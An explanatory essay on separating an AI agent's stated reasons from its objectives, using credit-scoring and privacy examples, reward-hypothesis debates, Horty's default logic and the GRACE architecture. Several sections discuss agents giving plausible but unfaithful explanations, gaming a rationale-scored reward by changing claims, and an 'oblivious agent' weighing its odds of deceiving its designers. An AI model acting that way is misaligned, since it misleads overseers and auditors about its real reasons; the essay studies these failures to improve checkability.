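# Separating stated justifications from objectives in AI agent specifications

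## Reasons, goals, rewards and stated rationales

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, in pursuit of something its designers want. The agent's specification sets out what the designers want and may also set out which considerations should count for or against the agent's choices, such as a customer's privacy or a legal prohibition. Many agents, especially those that run on large language models, also give an account of why they did what they did.

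The designer of an AI agent may write goals, norms and explanations into separate parts of the specification, or reduce them all to a number that the agent tries to maximize. This choice affects whether anyone can later check the agent's reasons. It is hard to discuss the choice without defining some terms, because philosophers, logicians and machine-learning researchers use words such as "goal" and "reason" in different senses.

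### An agent that designs credit-scoring models

In *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) built an agent that designs machine-learning models. In each round, a large language model proposes which inputs to use, what type of model to train and what settings to use. It also writes a short text giving its reasons. Software then trains the proposed model, measures its accuracy on records not used in training, and passes the scores back for the next round. A run lasts 16 to 19 rounds.

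One of the agent's six tasks is credit scoring. It uses the *German Credit dataset* (Hofmann, 1994), which contains 20 facts about each of 1,000 applicants to German banks and labels each applicant a good or bad credit risk. The facts include credit history, savings, length of present employment and a single field for "personal status and sex" (UCI Machine Learning Repository), as well as age and foreign-worker status (RDocumentation, *GermanCredit*). A lender may want to exclude some of these from its model even if they make it much more accurate.

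The agent designs a credit-scoring model, which then sorts applicants. The agent's text contains an average of between eleven and twelve claims per round about its own design choices, for instance that credit history is an important input. It does not tell a particular applicant why the bank refused a loan.

### Goals, reward functions and policies

A goal is a state of affairs that the designers mean the agent to bring about. The credit agent's goal could reasonably be stated as the bank lending to people who will repay and turning away those who will not. In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015) formalize the idea in logic: an agent ranks the outcomes it finds acceptable, and its goal is the one it prefers. In their example, Alice would most like to spend Saturday visiting John, then visiting her parents, then watching a film at home. When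 John is under home confinement and the law forbids visits, she goes to her parents. The prohibition changes what she commits to doing but not her ranking.

A reward function assigns a number to outcomes or actions, which training or search then tries to maximise. The simplest one for the credit agent is the accuracy of the model it designs, but maximising accuracy can differ from meeting the goal. Hofmann's data include a cost table that assigns a cost of 5 to classing a bad risk as good and 1 to classing a good risk as bad. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is a bad risk. Accepting the applicant has an expected cost of 5*p* and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so refusing has the lower expected cost when *p* is above one sixth. A model that maximises accuracy refuses only when *p* is above one half, so it accepts applicants between the two thresholds who would be refused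 under the cost table. The cost table is itself only another reward function. It is closer to what the bank wants, but it assigns the same cost of 5 to a bad loan of any size.

The word "objective" means whatever the specification or the training directs the agent to pursue, whether the designers wrote it as a goal or as a reward function.

What the agent does at any moment depends on its policy, a function from its internal state to an action. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, write one step of an agent's operation as

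*b*ₜ = *u*(*b*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),  *a*ₜ = π(*b*ₜ)

Here *o*ₜ is what the agent observes at step *t*, *u* is the rule that updates its internal state *b*, π is the policy and *a*ₜ is the action. In a language model, the internal state includes the conversation so far. The credit agent observes the scores of its earlier proposals, and its action is the next proposal.

A reward can influence an agent's actions through training or through search. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how reasoning models are trained. The model writes a chain of thought (the reasoning text before its answer or action), a reward function scores the result, and a policy update makes successful sequences more likely. Lee and colleagues use search instead. They keep the same language model throughout and use the reward to update a running estimate of which types of design do best. The next prompt includes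 a recommendation based on that estimate.

### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The terms introduced so far don't cover why an action is right or why the agent took it. Philosophers of action have a settled vocabulary for this, which Alvarez and Way set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reasons for Action* (2016, revised 2024).

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action or against it. Such reasons are "pro tanto", meaning that each has some weight but another may outweigh it. For example, someone has a reason to tell a joke if it is funny and a reason not to if it will embarrass someone else. In the credit case, the fact that an input predicts repayment counts in favour of using it, but the fact that it records the applicant's sex may count against using it. When both facts are true of the same input, the designer needs a way to settle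 the conflict. One option is a reason theory, which is a prioritised set of rules linking facts to the actions they favour.

A motivating reason is the consideration someone actually acted on. In the encyclopedia's example, a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for introducing it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit is then her motivating reason, although it does not justify the tax.

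An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why an agent acted. It need not favour the action or have figured in the agent's thinking. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity, but she has been faithful, so the killing is explained by the fact that he believes she was unfaithful. Likewise, a language model might include credit history in every proposal because the phrase often appears near "credit scoring" in its training text. That would explain the choice even though no one, including the model, weighed it as a consideration.

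Only normative reasons can go into a specification in advance. Lee and colleagues' reward has no term for which inputs are acceptable, but a lender could add a rule that if an input records the applicant's sex, that is a reason not to use it. A specification can also include bad considerations, as it would if the corrupt Chancellor wrote down her husband's company. Motivating reasons exist only once there is an action to motivate. A specification can require the agent to act on certain considerations and to report which ones it acted on, but the agent may not do so on every occasion. Its report of its motivating reason can also be wrong. The agent can offer an explanatory reason too, though an outside investigator may be better placed to find the true one.

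An agent's stated rationale is the reasons it gives, in words or symbols, for an action or design. The credit agent's stated rationale is the list of claims attached to each proposal. A chain of thought can also serve as a stated rationale, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that such text is "an interface, not a guarantee of reasoning".

Alvarez and Way do not count goals as motivating reasons. The goal of becoming rich moves people, but it is not a consideration in light of which they act, as "this job pays more" is. On this usage, "to raise accuracy" is not among the credit agent's reasons, while "accuracy falls without the savings field" could be. They admit that the usage is partly stipulative, and some philosophers reject it. A deeper dispute is whether normative reasons depend on goals at all. On desire-based accounts, a fact is a reason for someone to act only because it helps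 explain how the action would achieve something that person wants. On value-based accounts, reasons depend on good ends, whether or not anyone wants them. If desire-based accounts are right, the rule about applicants' sex gives the lender a reason only through something else the lender wants, such as staying within the law. A specification writer can record the rule without settling this dispute.

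A program's motivating reason is whatever consideration in fact made the difference to its action. Using the term this way doesn't commit anyone to a view about machine minds. Most philosophers now deny that motivating reasons are mental states, which makes the term easier to apply to software, and Jahn and colleagues treat moral agency in machines on an "as-if" basis.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and checkability

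Suppose the corrupt Chancellor tells Parliament that her tax will reduce child obesity. She gives a genuine normative reason for the tax but misreports her motivating reason. A listener who judges the speech by the quality of its argument will not notice the misreport.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish the plausibility of an explanation from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to readers, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if a developer trains a separate text generator on human-written explanations and attaches its output to another model's decisions, the text will sound right, but nothing will tie it to how that model made them.

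They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario". A judge given no explanation at least knows that the grounds of the prediction are unknown, and can discount it or demand an inquiry. A convincing false explanation removes the judge's motive to inquire, and a defendant who contests it is arguing against grounds that played no part in the prediction.

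In the credit data, one field records both marital status and sex. Suppose the agent includes this field because information about applicants' sex improved accuracy, but explains that marital status indicates a stable household. A reviewer would probably question the field if it came with no explanation, but may approve it after reading this one. The harm depends on the reader relying on the explanation as a true account of the agent's reasons. Someone who reads it only for ideas about useful inputs loses little if it is unfaithful.

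Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings of explanations as a measure of faithfulness. They argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it, so their ratings measure plausibility. Explanations can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it can never match that process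 completely.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, applied the distinction to language models' explanations of their own answers. There is no record of a model's "true" explanation to compare with the stated one, and both training on human feedback and the demand for agreeable interfaces push models towards text that people find convincing. The paper's examples come from GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, and its argument is about incentives, so it does not show how unfaithful any current model is.

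Even a faithful explanation can mislead a reader who misinterprets it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined text classifiers in which one component selects some of the words and a second makes a decision. Researchers had counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second component receives only those words. But the selector can encode its own decision in the pattern of the selection, for instance by choosing words near the start for one answer and near the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate model on the patterns with the words removed, and for one classifier of film reviews it recovered the decision 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. The second component could therefore have used the pattern, though the result does not prove that it did. They also object to calling such highlights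 "rationales", because the word suggests a human kind of intent that the system may lack.

A separate question is whether a stated rationale is checkable, meaning that some feasible test could show it to be false. The claim "Credit history is an important input" is checkable. Lee and colleagues test it by removing the input, retraining the model and seeing whether accuracy drops, without needing a human to grade the explanation. The claim "Credit history reveals an applicant's character" is not checkable with the same data, however persuasive a loan officer might find it. A checkable claim can still be false, and a test may cover less than the claim seems to assert. Removing credit history shows whether the finished model depends on it, but would not reveal whether the agent picked that input for some other reason.

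### Two ways of merging reasons with objectives

A flattened objective combines task goals and normative considerations into a single score or policy from which the separate parts can no longer be identified. Jahn and colleagues call this the flattening problem, and they apply it to agents that use one policy to decide both what works and what is permissible. For example, a lender might subtract 0.02 from the accuracy of any model that uses applicants' sex. A model that uses sex and has an accuracy of 0.74 would then score 0.72, the same as a model that doesn't use it and has an accuracy of 0.72. Nobody can tell from the score which model broke the rule, or whether the lender meant the rule as a legal prohibition or a mild preference.

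A rationale-scored reward adds a score for the stated rationale to the score for the task. Lee and colleagues' credit agent works under one, since its reward is the accuracy of the model plus a weighted score for how well its claims hold up when tested:

*R* = *Q* + λ · *s*

where *Q* is the accuracy, *s* the score for the rationale and λ the weight.

A flattened objective and a rationale-scored reward can each occur without the other. An agent that never explains itself can have a flattened objective, and the reward *R* above scores rationales but contains no norm about applicants. They also cause different failures. Under the lender's flattened score, an agent does better by breaking the rule whenever using the applicant's sex adds more than 0.02 to accuracy. Under a rationale-scored reward, the agent may be able to raise its score by changing what it claims about a model without changing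 the model. A lender who moves the rule about applicants' sex from the score to a separate constraint fixes the flattening, but if the λ term remains, the agent still earns reward for its choice of claims.

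## Whether reasons need their own place in the specification

The lender in the credit example can deduct points from any model that uses applicants' sex, or it can forbid this with a separate rule that no score can override. Jahn and colleagues think that most developers now do something like the first and should do the second. Part of their case is that merging such rules into the score causes practical problems. Another argument, from work on choice and preference, is that nobody can infer an agent's reasons from its choices alone. Both arguments conflict with an influential view in reinforcement learning that a single number can express anything a designer wants.

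### The flattening problem

Agents face several kinds of "ought" at once. Jahn and colleagues use the running example of an imaginary therapy chatbot, which ought to support the patient's treatment, keep confidences, and act when a patient is in danger. These demands sometimes conflict. If developers train a single policy on all of them, its behavior will reflect some way of resolving each conflict that nobody has written down.

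Jahn and colleagues see four problems with leaving a chatbot's norms implicit in its policy. The policy is opaque, so an auditor who learns that the chatbot disclosed a patient's location cannot find out on what grounds. It is also brittle, because implicit norms tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. A patient who objects to the disclosure has no stated rule to dispute and can only complain about the result. And anyone who wants to verify that the chatbot respects confidentiality must test the whole policy, since no separate part of it handles confidentiality.

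Separation would solve some of these four problems better than others. A written rule gives the patient something to contest and the verifier something smaller to check. Separation is less certain to reduce brittleness, because a rule to protect sensitive data applies only when something recognises the data as sensitive. In a chatbot, that is likely to be another trained network, which can also fail on unfamiliar cases. Jahn and colleagues accept that it is hard to decide whether a concrete act falls under an abstract description such as "protect privacy". They also argue that the four problems exist without measuring them. Their architecture, GRACE, uses a separate module to decide what is permissible. It exists in two proof-of-concept versions, and they have not yet evaluated how much it reduces task performance.

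### Reasons for having a goal at all

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want reasons to play a larger role in the agent. They distinguish instrumental reason, which works out how to achieve given ends, from substantive reason, which also considers what the ends should be. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of the "standard model" of AI, in which designers fix an objective and the machine optimises it. Designers find it difficult to state an objective precisely enough, so the machine delivers what they said instead of what they wanted, as when King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Russell would have the machine be uncertain about people's objectives and have to discover them, which gives it an incentive to ask before acting and to let people switch it off.

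Wright and Sparks regard this as an improvement, but they point out that people sometimes want things that aren't good to do. They want the machine to respond to normative reasons for adopting an end. They argue that a machine that finds sophisticated means to pointless ends is not really intelligent, even if people asked for those ends.

A specification writer can accept the flattening argument without going this far. A separate rule about applicants' sex does not change the credit agent's goal, but the kind of agent Wright and Sparks describe might conclude that the bank should not make these loans at all. Some lenders would welcome that warning, but few would want the agent to act on it. In their extended abstract, Wright and Sparks do not explain how such an agent would weigh reasons, or who would correct it when it misjudged whether a goal was worth pursuing.

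### One choice, several possible reasons

Suppose an agent is choosing how to prepare a report for a client. Option A uses data already on file and has a task value of 8. Option B sends the client's records to an outside service, which breaches her privacy, and has a task value of 12. The designers have combined task value and privacy into one score by subtracting 5 for a privacy breach, so B scores 7 and the agent picks A. It explains that "B would breach privacy".

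The explanation is true, and it identifies the deciding factor, because B would have scored 12 without the deduction. But the client will probably take it to mean that the agent does not breach privacy. On the next report, B has a task value of 14, so it scores 9 after the deduction, and the agent sends her records out. An agent with a strict rule against breaches would have picked A both times. Since both agents make the same first choice and could explain it in the same words, the client cannot tell from that choice which agent she is dealing with.

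A third agent might have no term for privacy. Its designers subtract 5 whenever it uses the outside service, because the service charges a fee. This agent also picks A the first time, and if it gives the same explanation, the explanation is false. We can't detect this from the second report, because the agent then behaves just like the one that deducts 5 for breaches. We need a case that separates the breach from the fee. For example, if the client consents to sharing her records, B no longer breaches her privacy but still costs money.

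| Options on offer | Agent that deducts 5 for a breach | Agent with a strict rule against breaches | Agent that deducts 5 for the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worth 8; B worth 12, with a breach | A | A | A |
| A worth 8; B worth 14, with a breach | B | A | B |
| A worth 8; B worth 12, client consents | B | B | A |

The last two cases together distinguish the three agents. But a tester would think of the third case only if she already suspected that the fee might be the real reason.

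### How little behaviour settles

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved how many such rival accounts there are. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what people do and infers what they want, but the mathematics applies to any policy. They split an agent into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is whatever procedure turns the reward function into behaviour, mistakes and biases included. An account of an agent with policy π is a pair that satisfies

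*p*(*R*) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner outputs π when given that reward function. One such planner *p* outputs π whatever reward function it receives. So an observer who knew what an agent would do in every situation still could not rule out any reward function.

Choosing the simplest account does not help, as Armstrong and Mindermann show, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward together. One very short account combines the planner just described with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and adds a planner that takes the action with the highest reward at each step. Both are barely longer than the policy itself, yet neither adds any information about what the agent wants beyond what it does. A sensible account of someone's wishes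 and biases will usually be longer.

Every account also has a mirror image of about the same length, with the opposite reward function and a planner that minimises reward where the original maximises it. An agent that avoids privacy breaches therefore behaves exactly like one that wants to commit them but always chooses the action that least serves that aim. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observers reject the second description because of assumptions they bring to the case, since nothing in the behaviour rules it out. Their results about simplicity are partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and they hold only for "reasonable" languages.

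The people who build an agent know more than an observer does. If the agent is a search program that demonstrably picks the option with the highest written score, they know the planner, so most of the ambiguity disappears. If the agent is a trained network, they know the reward function used in training, but they cannot tell from that alone what the finished network computes.

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) gives a simple example of a reward function that fits behaviour without explaining it. An agent takes a needless detour. If the agent is supposed to reach its goals in as few steps as possible, no goal fits the detour. A reward function that gives zero for everything does fit it, because every course of action is then equally good.

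### Choices that do reveal reasons

We can learn more if we assume that an agent weighs its reasons consistently. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013), an agent has a set of motivating reasons and a "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of reasons. The agent prefers one option to another when the motivating reasons true of the first rank above those true of the second.

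Their example concerns health-care systems, which may or may not be available to everyone and may or may not be cheap for the person choosing. The person ranks having both features first, then availability alone, then cheapness alone, then neither. Which options she prefers depends on which of the two features motivate her:

| Choice | Moved by availability only | Moved by cheapness only | Moved by both |
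|---|---|---|---|
| Available and cheap, or neither | Available and cheap | Available and cheap | Available and cheap |
| Available but expensive, or restricted but cheap | Available but expensive | Restricted but cheap | Available but expensive |
| Available and cheap, or available but expensive | No preference | Available and cheap | Available and cheap |

The first choice gives no evidence of her reasons. The second shows whether she cares only about cost. If she doesn't, the third shows whether she cares only about availability or about both.

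Dietrich and List prove that a single weighing relation can represent all of an agent's preferences as its motivating reasons change if and only if two conditions hold. The agent must be indifferent between two options when the same motivating reasons are true of both. And when it acquires a new motivating reason that is true of neither option, its preference between them must stay the same. If reasons have their own entries in a specification, a developer can remove one and check the agent's choices against these conditions, which is hard to do with a person.

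The conditions can fail in ways that complicate a test. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) allow the properties that motivate an agent to vary with the context of choice. If the report-writing agent breaches privacy when B is worth 14, we can't tell from the choice alone whether it considered privacy and found that the prize outweighed it, or whether the larger prize stopped it from considering privacy at all.

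Even complete and consistent behaviour can fit more than one set of reasons. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, describe a moral theory by the properties it treats as relevant and by how it ranks sets of those properties. They show that more than one such structure will often give the same verdicts about what is permissible in every possible situation. The philosopher Jamie Dreier thinks little is at stake when two theories agree on every verdict, but Dietrich and List reply that anyone who cares why an act is right has to care which theory is true. Someone auditing an agent has a more practical worry, because she has seen only some of its choices, and two accounts of its reasons that fit those choices may predict different ones later.

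### The claim that one number is enough

The reward hypothesis, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and others attribute to Richard Sutton, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, makes the bolder claim that intelligence itself can be understood as serving to maximise reward. The paper says that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". If so, the report-writing agent needs no separate rule about privacy, and its designers only chose the wrong penalty.

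A larger penalty fixes the example. Suppose task values always lie between 0 and 20 and the designers subtract 21 for a breach. Any option with a breach then scores at most −1, which is below the minimum of 0 for options without one. The agent will therefore never choose a breach when an option without one is available, as the strict rule requires.

Developers already reason about bounds in this way. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) deals with search agents, which look up information before they answer a question. Their reward is a score from 0 to 1 for the answer, plus a bonus of at most 0.25 for progress in finding the right information. The limit ensures that a perfect answer always outranks one that scores zero. It does not always give answers priority over retrieval, since an answer that scores 0.6 with a full bonus totals 0.85 and outranks one that scores 0.8 with no bonus. For strict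 priority, the largest bonus would have to be smaller than the smallest possible difference between two unequal answer scores.

The penalty of 21 also works only under certain conditions. The hypothesis concerns the total over time, so the bound has to cover everything the agent can gain from a breach. If sending out the records once would add 3 to each of the next hundred reports, the agent gains 300 and loses 21. If an option has a one-in-ten chance of a breach, the average penalty is 2.1, so the agent accepts the risk for a gain of 3. A strict rule also needs a limit on risk, but whoever writes the rule has to set that limit openly. When every option involves a breach, a strict rule permits none of them, and the agent has to stop or ask for help. Under the score, the agent picks the breach with the highest score, unless the designers have included doing nothing among the options.

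### Where a single number fails

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies to Silver and his co-authors and argues for vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective. One of its arguments is that a single number cannot represent some kinds of priority. In a lexicographic ordering, for example, any improvement in the first consideration, however slight, outweighs any improvement in the second, just as a word starting with "a" comes before a word starting with "b" whatever letters follow.

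The penalty of 21 still works because a breach either happens or does not. Suppose instead that privacy loss is the share of the client's information that an option exposes, which can take any value from 0 to 1, and that the designers want any reduction in exposure to outweigh any gain in the report. A penalty of 21 times the share is then too small, since two options whose shares differ by 0.01 differ by only 0.21 in penalty. Multiplying the share by 2,100 fixes that case but fails for a difference of 0.0001, and any larger multiplier also fails for some small enough difference. If the designers counted exposure in whole records, 21 per record would be enough. So whether one number can express a strict priority depends on how finely the designers measure the thing they put first.

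Vamplew and colleagues also note that adding up weighted objectives makes some compromises impossible to reach. Suppose one option rates 10 for quality and 0 for privacy, another rates 0 and 10, and a third rates 4 on both. If the weights add up to one, the third option always scores 4, and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. Designers who want neither concern neglected would choose the third. They could still get it from a single number by scoring each option on its lower rating, so the example counts only against weighted sums.

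Their most practical argument is that an agent that learns from separate numbers for quality and privacy can also learn how to do well under weights it is not currently using. If its operators later decide that privacy matters more, it can adapt almost at once. An agent that has only received the totals lacks the information to work out the new policy.

Other researchers have asked what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) lists the conditions under which the hypothesis is true, without affirming or refuting it. These conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory plus one more. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis means excluding goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. A lender who thinks that no exchange rate exists between profit and discrimination cannot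 state that view as a reward. The textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

### Behaviour, or what a reader can check

The two sides therefore disagree about behaviour in some cases, such as graded privacy losses and values that a designer refuses to trade off. In many ordinary cases, though, task values are bounded, a breach either happens or does not, and a safe alternative is always available. The penalty and the strict rule then produce the same choices, and the two sides disagree only about what someone can learn from reading the specification.

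A case from the economist Amartya Sen, which Dietrich and List use in their work on moral theories, shows how the two questions differ. A polite guest does not take the largest slice of cake. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she may take the medium or the small one. Offered only the medium and the small, she has to take the small one. No fixed ranking of the slices fits both verdicts, because the medium slice would have to tie with the small one and also rank below it. A ranking becomes possible if "the medium slice when a larger one is available" counts as a different option from "the medium slice when it is the largest". Dietrich and List prove that redescribing the options in this way works for any set of verdicts. But the resulting ranking only restates the verdicts and doesn't mention politeness. A defender of the single number can save it in the same way, but the reader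 still won't learn why the agent should behave as it does.

People can understand numerical objectives when they can see what each number stands for. Rani and colleagues asked people without AI expertise to write and interpret objectives for simple tasks, some as goals and some as reward functions. The participants strongly preferred goals but handled reward functions just as accurately. The reward functions were written out, with each number attached to a stated fact or action. Similarly, a reader who sees "task value minus 21 for a breach" can work out that the agent will not breach privacy as long as task values stay below 21. She could not work this out from a score of 7 or a trained policy alone. The separate considerations are lost when they are combined into a total or a policy, and a designer can avoid the first loss by keeping the formula.

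The formula still omits the reason for the number 21. Suppose that a year later someone gives the agent a new kind of report with a task value of 30. Sending the records out now scores 9, which beats option A's 8, so the agent breaches privacy even though nobody has changed the line about privacy. To prevent this, the person who added the report would have needed to know that 21 was meant as a prohibition and depended on an upper limit of 20 for task value. A separate rule would still have applied after the change. Even a note beside the number explaining its purpose would have given a reviewer a chance to notice the problem.

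A designer can therefore keep reasons separate in the specification and still train the agent on one number derived from them. Deriving the number is easy, but recovering the reasons from it is not, so the designer should keep the reasons. Jahn and colleagues would still object, because they oppose merging considerations inside the running agent and count an objective as flattened even when it has several dimensions. A well-documented reward makes the designers' intentions readable, but a verifier still has to test the whole trained policy to find out whether its behavior matches them.

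### Reasons that do no work

A reason can have its own line in the specification without influencing the agent. If the developers add "never breach a client's privacy" to the report-writing agent's documentation but keep training it with the deduction of 5, it will still breach privacy whenever the task value is high enough, and its explanations may quote the rule. The client is then worse off than she would be without the rule, because the quoted rule gives her grounds to stop asking questions.

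This is a good objection to separation that exists only on paper. Developers can meet it by building the agent so that the rule constrains its choices, for instance by removing every option that would break the rule before the agent compares scores. They can also test the rule by deleting it. If the agent's choices never change, even in cases where breaking the rule would raise its score, the rule had no effect.

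The same test works on the deduction of 5 if the agent calculates the formula each time it chooses. Once training has absorbed either the rule or the deduction into a network, testers have no line to delete and must vary the situations instead, as in the table of three agents. For checking an agent's reasons, keeping each reason as a separate working part of the running agent therefore matters more than writing it as a rule.

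### Agents that are not told their purpose

Some designs keep information from the agent on purpose. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes "oblivious agents", which maximise a score they cannot inspect. The agent can submit a possible situation to this hidden function and receive a number, but it cannot look inside, and it forgets the number once it has chosen. It also cannot erase anything else from its memory. Its full score for a situation is

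*u* = *w* − *k*

where *w* is the hidden score and *k* is a penalty that grows with how much the agent knows about the hidden function.

Garcia argues that such an agent will try to do what its designers intend. If it misbehaves, they will step in and tell it what it did wrong, which reveals something about the hidden function and so triggers the penalty. A sufficiently intelligent agent foresees this, works out what the designers would approve of and does that. It would prefer a misaligned situation *m* to an aligned situation *a* only if *w*(*m*) − *k* were greater than *w*(*a*), so the designers make *k* larger than any possible difference between *w*(*m*) and *w*(*a*).

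This argument repeats the one for a large privacy penalty and has the same weakness under uncertainty. Suppose the agent gains 1 by misbehaving and thinks it has a 99% chance of deceiving its designers. It expects to lose only a hundredth of *k*, so *k* has to exceed 100 to deter it. At 99.9%, *k* has to exceed 1,000. Garcia is right that for any agent less than certain of success, some penalty is large enough to deter it, but no penalty fixed in advance deters every such agent. He also concedes that the agent's best strategy might be to change what the designers want. The paper reports no experiment because he thought no agent at the time could model other minds well enough.

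If the design did work, it would show that an agent can behave well without knowing its purpose. Specifications would still need written reasons, because designers and auditors read them too and can know what the agent does not. An oblivious agent could not truthfully explain its actions by citing its purpose. Its honest explanation would be something like "I expected the designers to approve", and a checker would have to examine its beliefs about the designers.

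The proposal fits badly with the kind of correction that Jahn and colleagues recommend, in which an overseer tells the agent that an act was impermissible and why. Receiving that information punishes an oblivious agent, so the agent has a motive to avoid it. Designers who want to hide a score for another reason, such as making it harder to game, need not hide the rules too. The report-writing agent has to know that breaches are forbidden, but it does not need to know how anyone will grade its reports.

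## Writing reasons as rules with priorities

Developers can make each reason a working part of an agent by writing it as a rule that a program consults whenever the agent acts. These rules will sometimes conflict, so the program also needs a way to determine which prevail. The philosopher John Horty developed a logic for doing this in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence have since used his logic in several agent designs, including GRACE.

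### Default rules

A default rule links a fact to an action that the fact favours, and it applies unless a stronger rule stands against it. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, restate Horty's logic compactly. A default theory has three parts:

Δ = ⟨*W*, *D*, <⟩

*W* holds the background facts, *D* holds the default rules, and < is a priority order on the rules. The order may be partial, so the writer doesn't have to rank every pair of rules.

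Take the field in the credit data that records both marital status and sex. A lender could write two rules:

- δ₁: if a field predicts repayment, include it.
- δ₂: if a field records the applicant's sex, leave it out.

The lender gives δ₂ priority over δ₁, written δ₁ < δ₂. The background facts are that this field predicts repayment, that it records sex, and that nobody can both include a field and leave it out.

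The answer is obvious here, but a program needs a procedure that still works with fifty rules. Horty's procedure takes each set of rules that the agent might accept, called a scenario *S*, and applies three tests to every rule δ. Prem(δ) means the rule's premise, Conc means conclusions, and ⊢ means "logically implies".

- A rule is triggered if its premise follows from the background facts and the conclusions of the accepted rules: *W* ∪ Conc(*S*) ⊢ Prem(δ).
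- A rule is conflicted if those facts and conclusions imply the opposite of its own conclusion: *W* ∪ Conc(*S*) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ).
- A rule is defeated if some triggered rule δ′ has higher priority and an incompatible conclusion: δ < δ′ and *W* ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ).

A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is "proper" if its binding rules are exactly the rules in it, and an ideal reasoner accepts only proper scenarios. For the two credit rules, the tests come out as follows:

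| Rules the agent accepts | Binding rules if the lender sets no priority | Binding rules if δ₂ has priority |
|---|---|---|
| None | δ₁ and δ₂ | δ₂ |
| δ₁ | δ₁ | None |
| δ₂ | δ₂ | δ₂ |
| δ₁ and δ₂ | None | None |

Without a priority, accepting δ₁ alone and accepting δ₂ alone both pass, so the agent could justify using the field or leaving it out. With the priority, only δ₂ passes, and the agent leaves the field out. Its justification is the calculation that led to this choice. The field records applicants' sex, and the rule against such fields outranks the rule in favour of predictive ones. An auditor with the facts, the rules and their priorities can repeat the calculation and must get the same answer.

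The losing rule, δ₁, stays in the theory and is binding again when the agent considers credit history, which doesn't record sex. As with any strict rule, no gain in accuracy can outweigh δ₂.

The drawback is that weaker reasons do not add up. Each rule is compared individually, so ten low-ranked reasons for including a field cannot together outrank one higher-ranked reason for leaving it out. A writer who thinks some combination of reasons should prevail must add a rule with that combination as its premise, and rank it. Exceptions also require new rules. If a regulator orders the lender to test its model for sex discrimination, the lender needs the field after all and must add a higher-ranked rule about such orders. Horty also describes theories in which reasons can change the priorities, but Baum and colleagues use a fixed order.

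### GRACE's three modules

In GRACE, Jahn and colleagues replace an agent's single policy with three modules that run one after another. Leaving out the internal state that each module keeps, one step is

Φ = MM(*o*ₜ)

*a*′ = DMM(Φ, *o*ₜ)

*a*ₜ = Guard(*a*′, Φ, *o*ₜ)

The moral module, MM, applies the reason theory to the current observation *o*ₜ and outputs Φ, the set of permitted kinds of action. The decision-making module, DMM, which contains the original agent, receives Φ and proposes the action *a*′ that it estimates to be most useful. The Guard checks the proposal against Φ and either lets it through as the action *a*ₜ or blocks it. If the proposal is blocked, either the decision-making module tries again or the Guard suggests a different action.

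Only the moral module has to use explicit logic. The decision-making module can be a language model or any other kind of agent. Jahn and colleagues write about ethics, but they say the same design could enforce laws or a company's policies, which is what the lender would want from it.

An agent carries out small operations, such as dialling a number or generating the next few words. Reasons usually concern broader kinds of action, such as protecting someone's privacy, and many different sequences of operations can count as the same kind. The moral module therefore permits or forbids kinds of action, and the Guard has to check whether dialling this number now would count as a permitted kind. This check is sometimes easy and exact, but when the outcome is uncertain, the Guard can only estimate the answer.

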